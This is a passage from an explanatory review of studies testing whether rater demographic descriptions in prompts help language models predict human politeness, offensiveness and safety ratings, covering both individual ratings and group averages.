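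These descriptions also included gender, race, occupation and education. Claude's politeness scores moved by 0.25 points for retired people, so being retired could account for much of the apparent effect of age. Irrelevant details such as a star sign or house number sometimes moved the scores more than the real descriptions did. A change from the default can also move a score away from the ratings of the people described.

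Orlikowski and colleagues did compare prompted ratings with human ones in their 2025 study, but again with all four traits together. Describing the rater in the prompt raised Llama 3 8B's macro F1 by about three points for politeness, but in most other tasks it made little difference or lowered the score slightly. With the larger 70B version, it slightly improved predictions of politeness ratings and worsened those of offensiveness and safety ratings.

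Occhipinti and colleagues tested descriptions of raters that gave a single trait, such as age, or a pair of traits. Averaged over all groups, the descriptions made little difference to how closely instruction-tuned models' ratings matched people's. But they moved the models' ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. An average over all age bands could therefore hide gains for some bands and losses for others.

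### Predicting group averages

Age can help much more in predicting a group's average rating than in predicting one person's rating. In the invented example, knowing that someone is older reduces the expected squared error for that person's rating by only 3%. For the average rating of 100 older people, it reduces the error by 78%, because most of the differences between individuals cancel out.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in POPQUORN, DICES and D3CODE, using raters' whole profiles. When predicting individual ratings, prompted models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive and inoffensive ratings) of 0.587 without profiles and 0.588 when they reasoned about the rater's profile. When predicting the share of all raters who found a text offensive, adding profiles and reasoning reduced the models' average squared error from 0.191 to 0.128.

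Some of that improvement could occur even if the profiles were wrong. If a model without profiles gives the same yes-or-no answer for every rater, its predicted share can only be 0% or 100%, while the true share is usually in between. Profiles make the answers vary, which brings the predicted share closer to the middle. Profiles also improved the models' direct estimates of how people in general would rate a text, even though those estimates should not depend on who the rater is.
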